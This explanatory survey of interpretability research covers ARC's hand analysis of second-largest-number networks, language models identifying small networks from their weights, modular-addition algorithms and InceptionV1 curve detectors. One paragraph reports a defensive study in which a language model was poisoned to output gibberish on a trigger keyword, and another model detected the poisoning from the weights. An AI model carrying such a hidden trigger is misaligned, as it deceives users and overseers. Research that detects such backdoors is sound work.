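If the list is 1, 3, the first number gives the neurons totals of 1 and −1. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the activations are (1, 0). When the 3 arrives, the first neuron gets −1 from itself and 3 from the input, which makes 2. The second gets 1 from the first neuron and −3 from the input, which makes −2, and ReLU turns that into 0. The activations are now (2, 0) and the outputs are (2, −2). The first output is larger, so the network correctly picks the first position.

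For any pair of numbers, the first neuron ends up with the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and the second neuron with the amount by which the first exceeds the second. Only one of these amounts can be above zero, so the hand-built network is always right.

ARC first rescaled the trained network's neurons so that the weights in *U* became exactly 1 and −1. This didn't change the network's answers, because of the rescaling symmetry described in the previous section. All ten weights then had the same signs as in the table, but some differed in size. Each neuron's weight to itself lay between −1 and 0, and its weight to the other neuron was at least 1.

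That is enough to work out nearly everything the network does. Call the two numbers *x* and *y*, and suppose *x* is positive. After the first step, the first neuron holds *x* and the second holds 0. When *y* arrives, the totals are *y* − *px* and *rx* − *y*, where *p* is at most 1 and *r* is at least 1. There are three cases:

- If *y* is above *rx*, only the first neuron is active and the network picks the first position. This is correct, since *y* is larger than *x*.
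- If *y* is below *px*, only the second neuron is active and the network picks the second position, which is also correct.
- If *y* is in between, both neurons are active and the answer depends on the balance between them.

A negative *x* gives three more cases. The plane of possible inputs divides into six regions, and within each the outputs are a linear function of *x* and *y*. In four of the regions the answer is right whatever the exact weights are, so mistakes can happen only in the two middle regions.

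Let *s* be the combined size of the two output weights from the first neuron, and *t* the same for the second neuron. When both neurons are active, the network switches from one answer to the other at

*y* = *x* (*sp* + *tr*)/(*s* + *t*).

It should switch at *y* = *x*, so the fraction should be 1. In the hand-built network *p* and *r* are both 1, but *p* = 0.9, *r* = 1.2, *s* = 2 and *t* = 1 would work equally well. No single weight has a correct value, so a reader who looked only at *p* could not tell whether 0.9 was a mistake.

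In the trained network, the fraction is within about 1/2,048 of 1. Random pairs from the bell curve are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the share of the full circle between the line where the network switches and the line *y* = *x*. The angle between these lines is about 1/4,096 of a radian on each side of the origin, or 1/2,048 in total. Dividing by 2π gives one mistake in about 13,000 pairs, very close to the rate ARC measured.

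### What ARC counts as an explanation

ARC calls a calculation like this a mechanistic estimate, because it deduces the network's accuracy from its weights. People usually measure accuracy by sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting its mistakes. For ARC, explaining a network means making a mechanistic estimate of how well it does the task it was trained for. Some estimates are very poor, such as guessing, without looking at the weights, that a network choosing among ten positions will be right 10% of the time.

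To judge whether an estimate amounts to full understanding, ARC uses surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. A check that would succeed half the time by chance costs one bit, and a check that would succeed one time in 2,048 costs 11. If the network's accuracy is still surprising after all the checks, that costs extra. For the 10-weight network nothing was left over, and the checks came to about 40 bits:

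| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether each weight in *W* is larger or smaller than 1, ignoring its sign | 4 |
| Which of the two numbers counts for more in each of the four outer regions | 4 |
| The fraction in the two middle regions, to one part in 2,048 | 22 |

(The third row seems to follow from the second, because the relative importance of *x* and *y* in each outer region is just one of the weights in *W*. On that count the total would be 36.)

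ARC claims to fully understand a network if the total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it, which measures how far training narrowed down the possible weights. Nobody has an exact figure for this number, and ARC argues only that 40 bits is plausible, since training probably had to tune the fraction in the middle regions. The criterion is precise in principle, but applying it takes some judgement even for ten weights.

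ARC's other test compares how efficiently a mechanistic method and sampling estimate a network's accuracy. Measuring an error rate of 1 in 13,000 by sampling takes tens of thousands of runs, while the deduction above takes a few operations. Larger networks make more mistakes, which makes sampling hard to improve on. Sampling 10,000 random lists would measure the 432-weight network's accuracy with a typical error of only about 0.2 percentage points. ARC conjectures that for any computing budget, some mechanistic method can do at least as well as sampling if it is given suitable advice about the network.

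### Where the analysis stops

The 32-weight network already has too many regions for ARC to accept a case-by-case check as an explanation. ARC's researchers noticed that parts of the network are nearly symmetrical, which let them cover several cases with one check. The resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. They think they more or less understand the network, though they are less sure than with the smaller one. They also used what they had learned to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time, compared with 98.5% for the trained network.

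The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so this approach is hopeless for the 432-weight network, which reads ten numbers. ARC looked for neurons with recognisable jobs instead. After rescaling, it found that neurons 2 and 4 (it numbers them from 0 to 15) hardly depend on any of the others. When a number *x* arrives, they and two of their neighbours are approximately

- neuron 2: ReLU(old neuron 2 + old neuron 4)
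- neuron 4: ReLU(*x* − old neuron 2 − old neuron 4)
- neuron 6: ReLU(old neuron 2 − *x*)
- neuron 7: ReLU(old neuron 2 + old neuron 4 − *x*)

If a list begins 2, 3, 1, these formulas give:

| After reading | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Neurons 2 and 4 always add up to the largest number so far, or to zero if there has been no positive number. Neuron 7 holds the gap between that maximum and the latest number. Neuron 6 does the same but ignores the second-to-last number. In the last row that number is the 3, so neuron 6 compares the 1 with the 2. Neuron 1 ignores the third-to-last number in the same way. Ignoring a number is useful because the maximum of a list without its largest number is the second-largest number.

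ARC extended this idea by building a network by hand that computes all ten of these "leave-one-out" maxima. It is right 99% of the time, but it needs 22 neurons, or 726 weights by the formula above. The trained network has only 16 neurons, and ARC could not match most of them to neurons in its own design. Most of the 11 neurons that ARC had not explained are connected to many others, with no small group to isolate. The formulas for the first five are also only approximate, and the errors matter more for neurons that depend on several others. ARC had no way to handle those errors, so it could not use its partial explanation to estimate the network's accuracy well.

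### Is the standard too high?

Most people would say that a good mechanic understands an engine, even if the mechanic can't calculate from the drawings how often it will fail. ARC seems to be asking for something like that calculation. Someone who knows that neurons 2 and 4 keep a running maximum can predict what those neurons will do with a new list, and it would be unreasonable to say that this person understands nothing about the network.

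But the network is also poorly understood by ordinary standards, since ARC has no description of what most of the neurons do. A person could run the network by hand, because each list takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications, so it is close to simulatable in Lipton's sense. Running it by hand would give the network's answer without explaining why it is usually right.

Asking for a number also exposes weaknesses in an explanation that a list of plausible labels would hide. An explanation based on leave-one-out maxima sounds convincing and leads to a network with 99% accuracy, but the trained network gets 95.3%, so it must also be doing something else. ARC also wants to estimate the probability of very rare failures, which random tests can miss.

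In one respect, ARC's goal is less demanding than understanding, because a computer program could produce an excellent mechanistic estimate without giving anyone a description they could follow. ARC expects any solution for the 432-weight network will have to be mostly algorithmic, and says "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach. A solution would show that the weights contain enough information to deduce the accuracy efficiently, but people might still be unable to say what each neuron does.

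ARC invited others to find a mechanistic estimate for the network that matches sampling, and several readers tried. One of them, Keane, found that the network became 100% accurate when every number except the largest two was set to zero, and that removing almost any neuron badly damaged the network. Keane also agreed with ARC that neuron 7 compares the latest number with the running maximum. Another reader found that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 are well approximated by a formula that uses the largest number so far, the second-largest and how long ago the largest appeared.

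Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step. Once that is known, ReLU no longer complicates the calculation, and matrix multiplication gives the final activations. This is progress, but it needs a separate matrix for every pair of positions the two largest numbers can occupy, or 90 matrices for a list of ten. The formula also leaves out the other eight numbers. If the network is perfect without them, they must cause its mistakes, so the formula cannot explain why the accuracy is 95.3%. Keane was unsure whether the work met ARC's brief.

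### Language models that read weights as text

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) used language models to read networks 40 times larger. The researchers trained four networks to play simple versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a 10 × 10 grid. They pasted each network's 17,253 weights into a prompt and asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, which game the network played. Astra had no calculator and could not run code. It named all four games correctly, with 99% confidence for Breakout.

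The layout of these networks makes their weights much easier to interpret. The networks receive five kinds of information about each of the 100 squares, such as whether it contains the player's piece, a moving object or a reward, and the prompt listed what each input represented. These 500 inputs connect to the 32 neurons of the first layer through 16,000 weights, or 93% of the total. A weight changes during training only if its input is sometimes active, so the weights for squares that a piece never visits stay close to their small starting values. The first layer is therefore almost a map of the game. Breakout's paddle, for example, appears as a row of large weights along the bottom.

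In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) made such maps with three lines of Python and argued that a person could recognise at least three of the games from them. That seems right, and it means these networks come with labels on most of their weights, while ARC's networks do not.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute tested the claim further in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. They showed each of the four networks three times to Astra and to Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic. Each model was right all 12 times. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer, both models did no better than chance, so they must have been using the weights. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, reported that a smaller model running on his laptop recognised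 three of the games after 46 to 65 minutes on each. When Goworek and colleagues tested the same model, it was right in 50 of 132 attempts.

They also trained networks on three games of their own choosing, to see whether Astra could work out more than the layout. Astra could tell where things were but usually missed how the game worked. In Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to a mole and hits it by doing nothing for a turn. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but thought the player collected a mole by stepping on it. In another game, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra correctly described a descent past moving hazards to a moving target, but never noticed that the ship was firing the hazards, and called the game Frogger.

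The networks in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) had 13,586 weights and played Atari games by reading the 128 bytes of the console's memory, which have no spatial layout. Claude Opus 5.5 still named the game in 14 of 20 attempts, getting three of the four games right at least once. Published guides that list which byte records each object's position may have helped. Claude also identified all 10 untrained networks as untrained.

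The image networks in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) were larger, with about 125,000 weights. Ahmed trained them on five collections of pictures and gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight to three decimal places, without tools or class names. When asked which collection each network had learned from, Claude was right for three of nine. Two of those three had been trained on CIFAR-10, a very common set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, but Claude also answered CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on pictures of fast food. Asked a later version of the question, it described a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy as one for animal photographs.

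| Study | What the networks did | Weights in each | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takehi and colleagues | Grid games | 17,253 | 4 of 4 |
| Goworek and colleagues | The same grid games | 17,253 | 12 of 12 for each of two models |
| Kundu | Atari games | 13,586 | 14 of 20 |
| Ahmed | Image classification | about 125,000 | 3 of 9 |

These are small samples, as *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) pointed out about the original study. But one of Ahmed's experiments helps explain the pattern. CIFAR-10 lists its ten classes in a standard order, and Ahmed rearranged the outputs of a trained network so that the four vehicles were in different places. Claude correctly worked out from the weights which four outputs belonged together. The weights didn't contain the class names, so Claude supplied them from memory in the standard order. As a result, it labelled automobile and truck as deer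 and horse, and all nine of the pairs it interpreted were wrong.

Some of Claude's arithmetic was impressive. It correctly inferred that networks Ahmed had stopped very early had been through about three training updates. The networks store a running measure of variation that starts at 1 and keeps nine tenths of its old value after each update, and Claude saw values near 0.729, which is 0.9 cubed. But Claude said it had read only the first and last layers closely and had sampled the middle ones. Ahmed acknowledged that following 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply may be impossible for any reader.

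Language models can learn to follow weights through a whole network if the network is small and they have help from ordinary code. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model to predict the outputs of transformers with about 2,000 weights. In an early experiment, the model had to do several of the network's calculations at once, and its accuracy stuck at 45%, about what it could get by ignoring the weights it was supposed to use. When code broke the work into five steps and handled the operations between them, accuracy rose to 99%. This is a slow way to run a network, so on its own it explains no more than working through ARC's network by hand.

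Reading a network's weights can also be useful without explaining the network. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to compare the printed weights of two language models with 190 million parameters, one of which they had poisoned by training it to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra picked out the poisoned model in all 10 runs. When the poisoning was done in a short extra round of training at the end, Astra succeeded in 7 of 10 runs, and random guessing would do at least that well 17% of the time. Astra never found the keyword or described what the poisoned model did.

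Language models have read at least one large network completely, but that network had not been trained. Astra had written all 20,486 of its weights directly from the rules and source code of Breakout. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude each to translate the network into Python without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. The two models also agreed on how it worked: two neurons track the direction of the ball, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. The network has 47 times as many weights as the one ARC failed to understand, but only 815 of them are nonzero, and Astra had chosen those to carry out a plan. A network trained on the same game has hardly any weights at zero.

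## A network that learned modular addition

Training can also produce a network that follows an orderly procedure, even when its printed weights look like noise. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes such a procedure in a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 120 − 113, or 7.

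The network takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign as input. It looks up a list of 128 numbers for each of these three inputs, four attention heads combine the lists, and a layer of 512 ReLU neurons processes the result. The last step gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers. The network has about 227,000 weights, so a person reading one per second without a break could read them all in less than three days.

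There are 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the same data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking. A table of counts could not generalise to the unseen pairs, because each of them has a count of zero.

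### Adding with angles

The network arranges the numbers around a circle. At frequency *k*, the number *n* sits at the angle *wn*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p* and *p* is the modulus (113 here). Going all the way round the circle leads back to the start, so adding angles takes care of the wrapping. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding, which is the lookup table for inputs, turns *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and does the same for *b*. The network only has to store these values for 113 numbers, so it doesn't need to learn the sine function in general.
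2. The attention heads and neurons add the two angles, using the identities cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*).
3. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*). Because *c* is not an input, cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are constants that the network can store as weights.
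4. The network does this at several frequencies, adds up the results and picks the answer with the highest score.

The second step is the hard one, because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, while a network mostly adds up weighted inputs.

With *p* = 5 and *k* = 1, each unit corresponds to 72 degrees, so the inputs *a* = 3 and *b* = 4 become angles of 216 and 288 degrees. Their cosines are −0.809 and 0.309, and their sines are −0.588 and −0.951. The first identity gives −0.250 − 0.559 = −0.809, and the second gives −0.182 + 0.769, or about 0.588. These are the cosine and sine of 144 degrees, the angle for 2. The second column of the table shows the resulting scores, which peak at *c* = 2, the correct answer.

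| Answer *c* | Score with *k* = 1 | Score with *k* = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

The table also shows why the network uses more than one frequency. With *k* = 1, the right answer scores only 0.69 higher than its neighbours, but adding *k* = 2 widens the gap to 2.5. With 113 numbers, the gap at a single frequency can be even smaller. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct one. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total over the two frequencies is far below the correct answer's.

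### Finding the waves in the weights

Each of the 128 positions in the embedding holds a list of 113 weights, one for each input number. A list that mixes waves of several frequencies looks irregular when printed. A discrete Fourier transform rewrites the list as a constant plus sine and cosine waves of 56 frequencies. The transform is a rotation of the axes, like the one that hid the toy language model's features, but this one made the weights easier to read.

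The researchers could use it because the rows of the embedding have labels. Row 17 belongs to the number 17, and the rows have a natural order. The outputs have the same labels. To avoid the unlabelled space in between, the researchers multiplied the two matrices that lead from the neurons to the scores. Any rotation of that space cancels out in the product.

After the transform, only 6 of the 56 frequencies were sizeable in the embedding, and the later parts of the network used 5 of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A sine and a cosine at each of the 5 frequencies make ten directions, which reproduced the matrix from neurons to scores with an error of less than 0.55% of its size. Along each direction, a single wave in *a* + *b* explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the neurons' activity.

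The neurons also fell into groups by frequency. For 433 of the 512, a formula with sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. Five cosine waves explained 95% of the variance in the complete list of about 1.44 million scores, one for each combination of *a*, *b* and *c*.

A good fit doesn't prove that the network relies on the waves, so Nanda and colleagues also tested the account by ablation.

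| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove everything from the scores except the key frequencies | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing every answer with equal probability gives a loss of about 4.7, so without the ten directions the network does worse than guessing. Keeping only those directions makes the network slightly better, which suggests that what the description leaves out is mostly noise.

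Nanda pointed out a limitation of these ablations in an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research. The researchers first ran the network on every pair of inputs and then removed patterns from the results, so the tests show which patterns matter but not how the neurons produce them.

Four more networks with the same design each used a different set of three or four frequencies. Someone who knows that frequency 14 matters in one network can therefore expect to find waves in the next, though not necessarily at that frequency. The account also held for moduli of 53 and 109 and for transformers with two layers. Among networks trained in the same general way, the cosine formula explained 84% to 99% of the variance in the scores, except in one network with only two frequencies, where it explained 64%.

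The network receives 57 as a single symbol with no tens or units, so it does not add by lining up digits and carrying, as taught in school.

### Watching the algorithm form

Once the researchers knew the key frequencies, they went back to earlier snapshots of the network. They measured each snapshot's performance on all the data when its scores kept only those frequencies, and its performance on the training pairs with those frequencies removed.

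For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs, and removing the key frequencies made little difference. From then until pass 9,400, its performance on unseen pairs hardly changed, but it relied more and more on the waves. The sudden improvement came in the next phase, as the network shed what it had memorised. Training included weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every update, and the network could use the waves with smaller weights than it needed for memorising. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the network never generalised.

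Someone who only tested the network would have seen no progress for 8,000 passes, so the weights held information that its answers did not reveal. But Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually derive measures of such hidden progress from the finished network, then apply them to earlier snapshots. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they could not predict when the jump would come.

### The clock and the pizza

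The algorithm above became known as the clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that similar networks can add in another way. They worked modulo 59 and compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention they had fixed to give both inputs equal weight.

The second network averages the positions of the two inputs instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 6 and 10 all add up to 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each possible sum has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by finding the line nearest the midpoint. The lines divide the disc into slices, which is why the method is called pizza.

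This method has a weakness that the clock doesn't. The numbers 5 and 11 also add up to 4, but they are opposite each other, so their midpoint is at the centre, where all the lines meet. In the formula for the score, this appears as an extra factor:

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The factor shrinks towards zero as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. With an odd modulus, no two inputs are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close, and networks compensate for the small factor by using several circles. When the researchers isolated one circle at a time in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula only 75%.

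They then trained many networks with attention somewhere between fixed and ordinary, and found that the networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza to the clock as attention became more ordinary. Their explanation is that the clock requires multiplication, which attention can do, while the pizza only needs absolute values. Two neurons can easily compute an absolute value, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

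A less well-known result in the same paper is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to understand networks by reading their weights. Of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles by the researchers' strict criterion. Of those with two to four layers, 6% to 12% did. Some of the others used lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of that analysis for later.

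### How the neurons do it

Both accounts said what goes into the layer of neurons and what comes out, but not how one becomes the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked this out for networks of the pizza type. Leaving aside the factor that depends on *a* − *b*, a neuron in the group for one frequency computes roughly

ReLU(cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)),

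where φ is an angle that differs from neuron to neuron. Its output weight for answer *c* is close to cos(*wc* + 2φ), so the output angle is twice the input angle. A single neuron of this kind is active for about half of all angles and pushes up many wrong answers.

The right answer emerges when the neurons' contributions are added. If the angles φ are spread around the circle, the sum approximates an integral:

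∫ ReLU(cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)) cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

This is how students first learn to find the area under a curve, by adding up thin rectangles, with each neuron supplying one rectangle. With 12 evenly spaced neurons, the total for the right answer would be between 0.64 and 0.72, depending on the inputs. The exact value is 0.67. In the trained network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the error was 3% to 5%. They also trained 150 others. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies, and in those 100 the error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

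In the same analysis, the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the scores of this supposed pizza network, while the pizza formula explained only 86%. The neurons also carried a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which boosts the right answer for nearly opposite inputs and makes a pizza network's scores look like a clock's. We therefore can't tell which method a network uses from its scores alone.

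In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the two methods were not really different. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues, took all the neurons for one frequency and plotted their inputs for every pair of numbers. A clock network should produce a ring, because pairs with the same sum land on the same point. Both networks produced a filled disc, as a pizza network should, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

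This casts doubt on the second step of the original algorithm, at least as a description of what reaches the neurons, but not on the circles and frequencies. Nanda and colleagues had found two attention heads that multiplied waves together. The new work used a modulus of 59, so it isn't direct evidence about the network for 113, but the disc also appeared in the design that was supposed to produce clocks.

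McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe an abstract algorithm that all these networks share. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets someone identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. The networks do something approximately similar. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and several frequencies together leave only one. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

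### Turning an explanation into a proof

If people can misjudge a well-studied network for years, a test that doesn't depend on their judgement would help. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed using an explanation of a network to prove that it reaches at least a certain accuracy. The proof assumes the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out, so a poor explanation gives a weak guarantee rather than a false one.

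They tried this on transformers that pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The explanation is simple. The network pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next one down, and it copies whatever it attends to. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on 151 networks. Three of them show the trade-off:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Calculations |
|---|---|---|
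| Run every possible input | 99.9% | about 140 trillion |
| Use part of the explanation | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | about 2 million |

The first proof requires no understanding of the network. The second cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points, which is strong evidence that the explanation describes something real about the network. The third shows where the explanation falls short. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

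The main obstacle is that small errors multiply. The network's attention depends on a product of several matrices, each of which is nearly as simple as it is in the explanation. If the proof assumes that the leftover errors combine in the worst way, its estimate of the total error is orders of magnitude too large, and the guarantee is worthless. Gross and colleagues suggested settling for typical cases instead, which is closer to ARC's approach of estimating accuracy without guaranteeing it.

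Yip and colleagues found a similar gap with modular addition. Without running the network on every input, they proved upper bounds of 48% to 70% on the error of the rectangles. Any bound below 100% shows that the explanation accounts for some of the network's behavior, but the true error was only 3% to 5%. They knew that gaps and overlaps between rectangles partly cancel out, but had no efficient way to prove it.

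*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method can test any explanation of a network's mechanism, wherever it came from. But its best results so far come from networks small enough to check by running them on every input.

### Did the researchers know the answer in advance?

The researchers may have made the test too easy by choosing a task whose solution they could recognise. Mathematicians have long known that sines and cosines suit arithmetic on a circle, such as modular addition.

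Other researchers had already used modular addition to study grokking, and Nanda took it up because the network was so small that it should be possible to reverse-engineer. Nanda said on the AXRP podcast that the algorithm took a week and a half of "staring at the weights" to find and another week or two to refine, and was "emphatically not obvious in foresight". A researcher at DeepMind independently came up with the same algorithm, so other people who worked on the problem could find it too.

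Knowing about Fourier transforms also doesn't guarantee the result. Any list of 113 numbers can be rewritten as waves, but a random list would need all 56 frequencies, and this network used five. Researchers still made mistakes even though the mathematics was familiar, and that familiarity may even have made the clock look more convincing than it should have.

Newer work addresses the rest of the objection. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that an earlier theoretical analysis assumed waves were relevant, and tries to explain why training produces them by deriving them from the training data and the first corrections to the weights. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) follows two-layer networks from the start of training to the finished solution, and describes grokking as three stages in which weight decay removes the frequencies that the network doesn't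 need.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports a more striking test, using networks trained on data with so many wrong answers that they never learned to generalise. Their input weights still resembled square waves, which switch between two values. When the researchers read off the positions of these waves and built cleaner networks from them, accuracy rose from 0.40% to 95.8%. The researchers supplied the clean shape of the waves, so the improvement can't all be attributed to what the trained networks had learned. But the positions came from the weights, and nobody could have guessed from the networks' answers that the weights contained them.

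The objection is right that the method is limited. Mathematics suggested which coordinates to try, and the inputs came with labels in a useful order. Even simple tasks don't always offer that much help. Everyone knows how to find the second-largest number in a list, but that knowledge hasn't given ARC coordinates that make its 432-weight network for the task readable. There isn't even a known algorithm to look for in a network that recognises dogs in photographs.

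## InceptionV1: an image network with millions of weights

InceptionV1 recognises hundreds of kinds of things in photographs, including dogs, cars and clocks. Researchers at Google introduced the network in 2014 and trained it on ImageNet. It has several million weights, so a person reading one per second without stopping would need two to three months to read them all.

Chris Olah began trying to read those weights in 2018, and a group at OpenAI took the work further. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported that the weights between two neurons often made sense once they knew what each neuron detected, though they had expected something messy. By then they had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, long enough to read out every weight in the network, and they still considered this only a start.

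### Drawing weights as small pictures

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers had rarely looked at weights beyond a network's first layer. First-layer weights connect directly to the red, green and blue values of each pixel, so anyone can display them as an image. Deeper weights are harder to inspect because they connect one unlabelled neuron to another.

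InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means it repeats each neuron at every position in the image with the same weights. The weight from one kind of neuron to another therefore depends only on their relative positions. If the later neuron takes its input from a 5 × 5 patch, it has 25 weights for each kind of earlier neuron, and a person can draw those 25 as a small picture. The grid below uses invented numbers to imitate one that Olah and colleagues found.

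| | Far left | Left | Centre | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Upper | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Middle | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Lower | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The positive weights form an arch. If the earlier neuron has an activation of 1 at five points along the arch, the later neuron receives 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.9. If the five active points lie in a straight line across the middle row, the later neuron receives only 0.3.

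The weights alone don't show what the arch is made of. In the real network, the earlier neuron detected small curves, so the later one responded to small curves lined up along a larger curve. If the earlier neuron had detected patches of grass, the same 25 numbers would have made the later one respond to an arch of grass. A reader can interpret a weight here only after identifying the neurons it connects.

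Voss and colleagues compare this to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where a person has to name the values in the machine's registers before the instructions make sense. They name neurons mostly by using feature visualisation, in which a program starts with a random image and keeps adjusting the pixels to make one neuron fire (pass on a number above zero) as strongly as possible. The resulting image stands for that neuron in diagrams of the weights. Labelling neurons this way takes little effort, but if an image misrepresents its neuron, people will misread every weight attached to that neuron.

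Many connections in InceptionV1 also pass through a bottleneck, a narrow layer that combines the signals from many neurons into a few. Bottleneck neurons are often polysemantic, so the researchers multiplied the weights on either side of the bottleneck and drew the result. This avoids having to interpret the bottleneck neurons but ignores the bottleneck's ReLU.

Skipping a layer in this way can mislead. Some neurons fire for fine texture on the left and a smooth area on the right, and others fire for the reverse. A boundary detector in a later layer uses both kinds. When someone multiplies out the weights, the positive effect of texture through one kind cancels its negative effect through the other. The picture then suggests texture has no influence on the boundary detector, when it has a strong one.

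There are also far too many pictures for anyone to look at them all. The researchers generally drew the largest weights and left out the many small ones. Voss and colleagues said they did not know how much those small weights mattered.

### Ten neurons that detect curves

The group did its most thorough work on ten neurons in an early layer called 3b. Each seemed to detect curves at a different angle. Olah and colleagues offered seven kinds of evidence for this:

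| What they did | What they found |
|---|---|
| Adjusted an image to make a neuron fire strongly | The image filled with curves |
| Looked up the photographs that made it fire most | They had curves at the expected angle |
| Drew artificial curves | The neuron fired near its own angle, and not strongly for straight lines or sharp corners |
| Rotated a photograph | As one neuron stopped firing, the next one started |
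| Read the weights coming in | They amounted to a procedure for detecting curves |
| Looked at which later neurons used the output | These detected circles, spirals and other curved things |
| Wrote a replacement by hand | It behaved much like the original |

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines one of the ten neurons especially closely. Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. He used four groups, which were curves at the right angle, imperfect curves, curves at a very different angle and images with no curve. His groupings matched the activations well, and images that strongly activated the neuron almost always contained a curve.

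However, the neuron fired in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. When the researchers weighted cases by activation strength, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. They attributed the rest to noise and labelling mistakes. Cammarata had looked at so many curves that he was seeing afterimages, and when the researchers checked which parts of the photographs labelled as having no curves had activated the neuron, they found faint curves in many of them. This explanation is reasonable, but the blind sorting is better evidence because Cammarata did it before he knew the answers.

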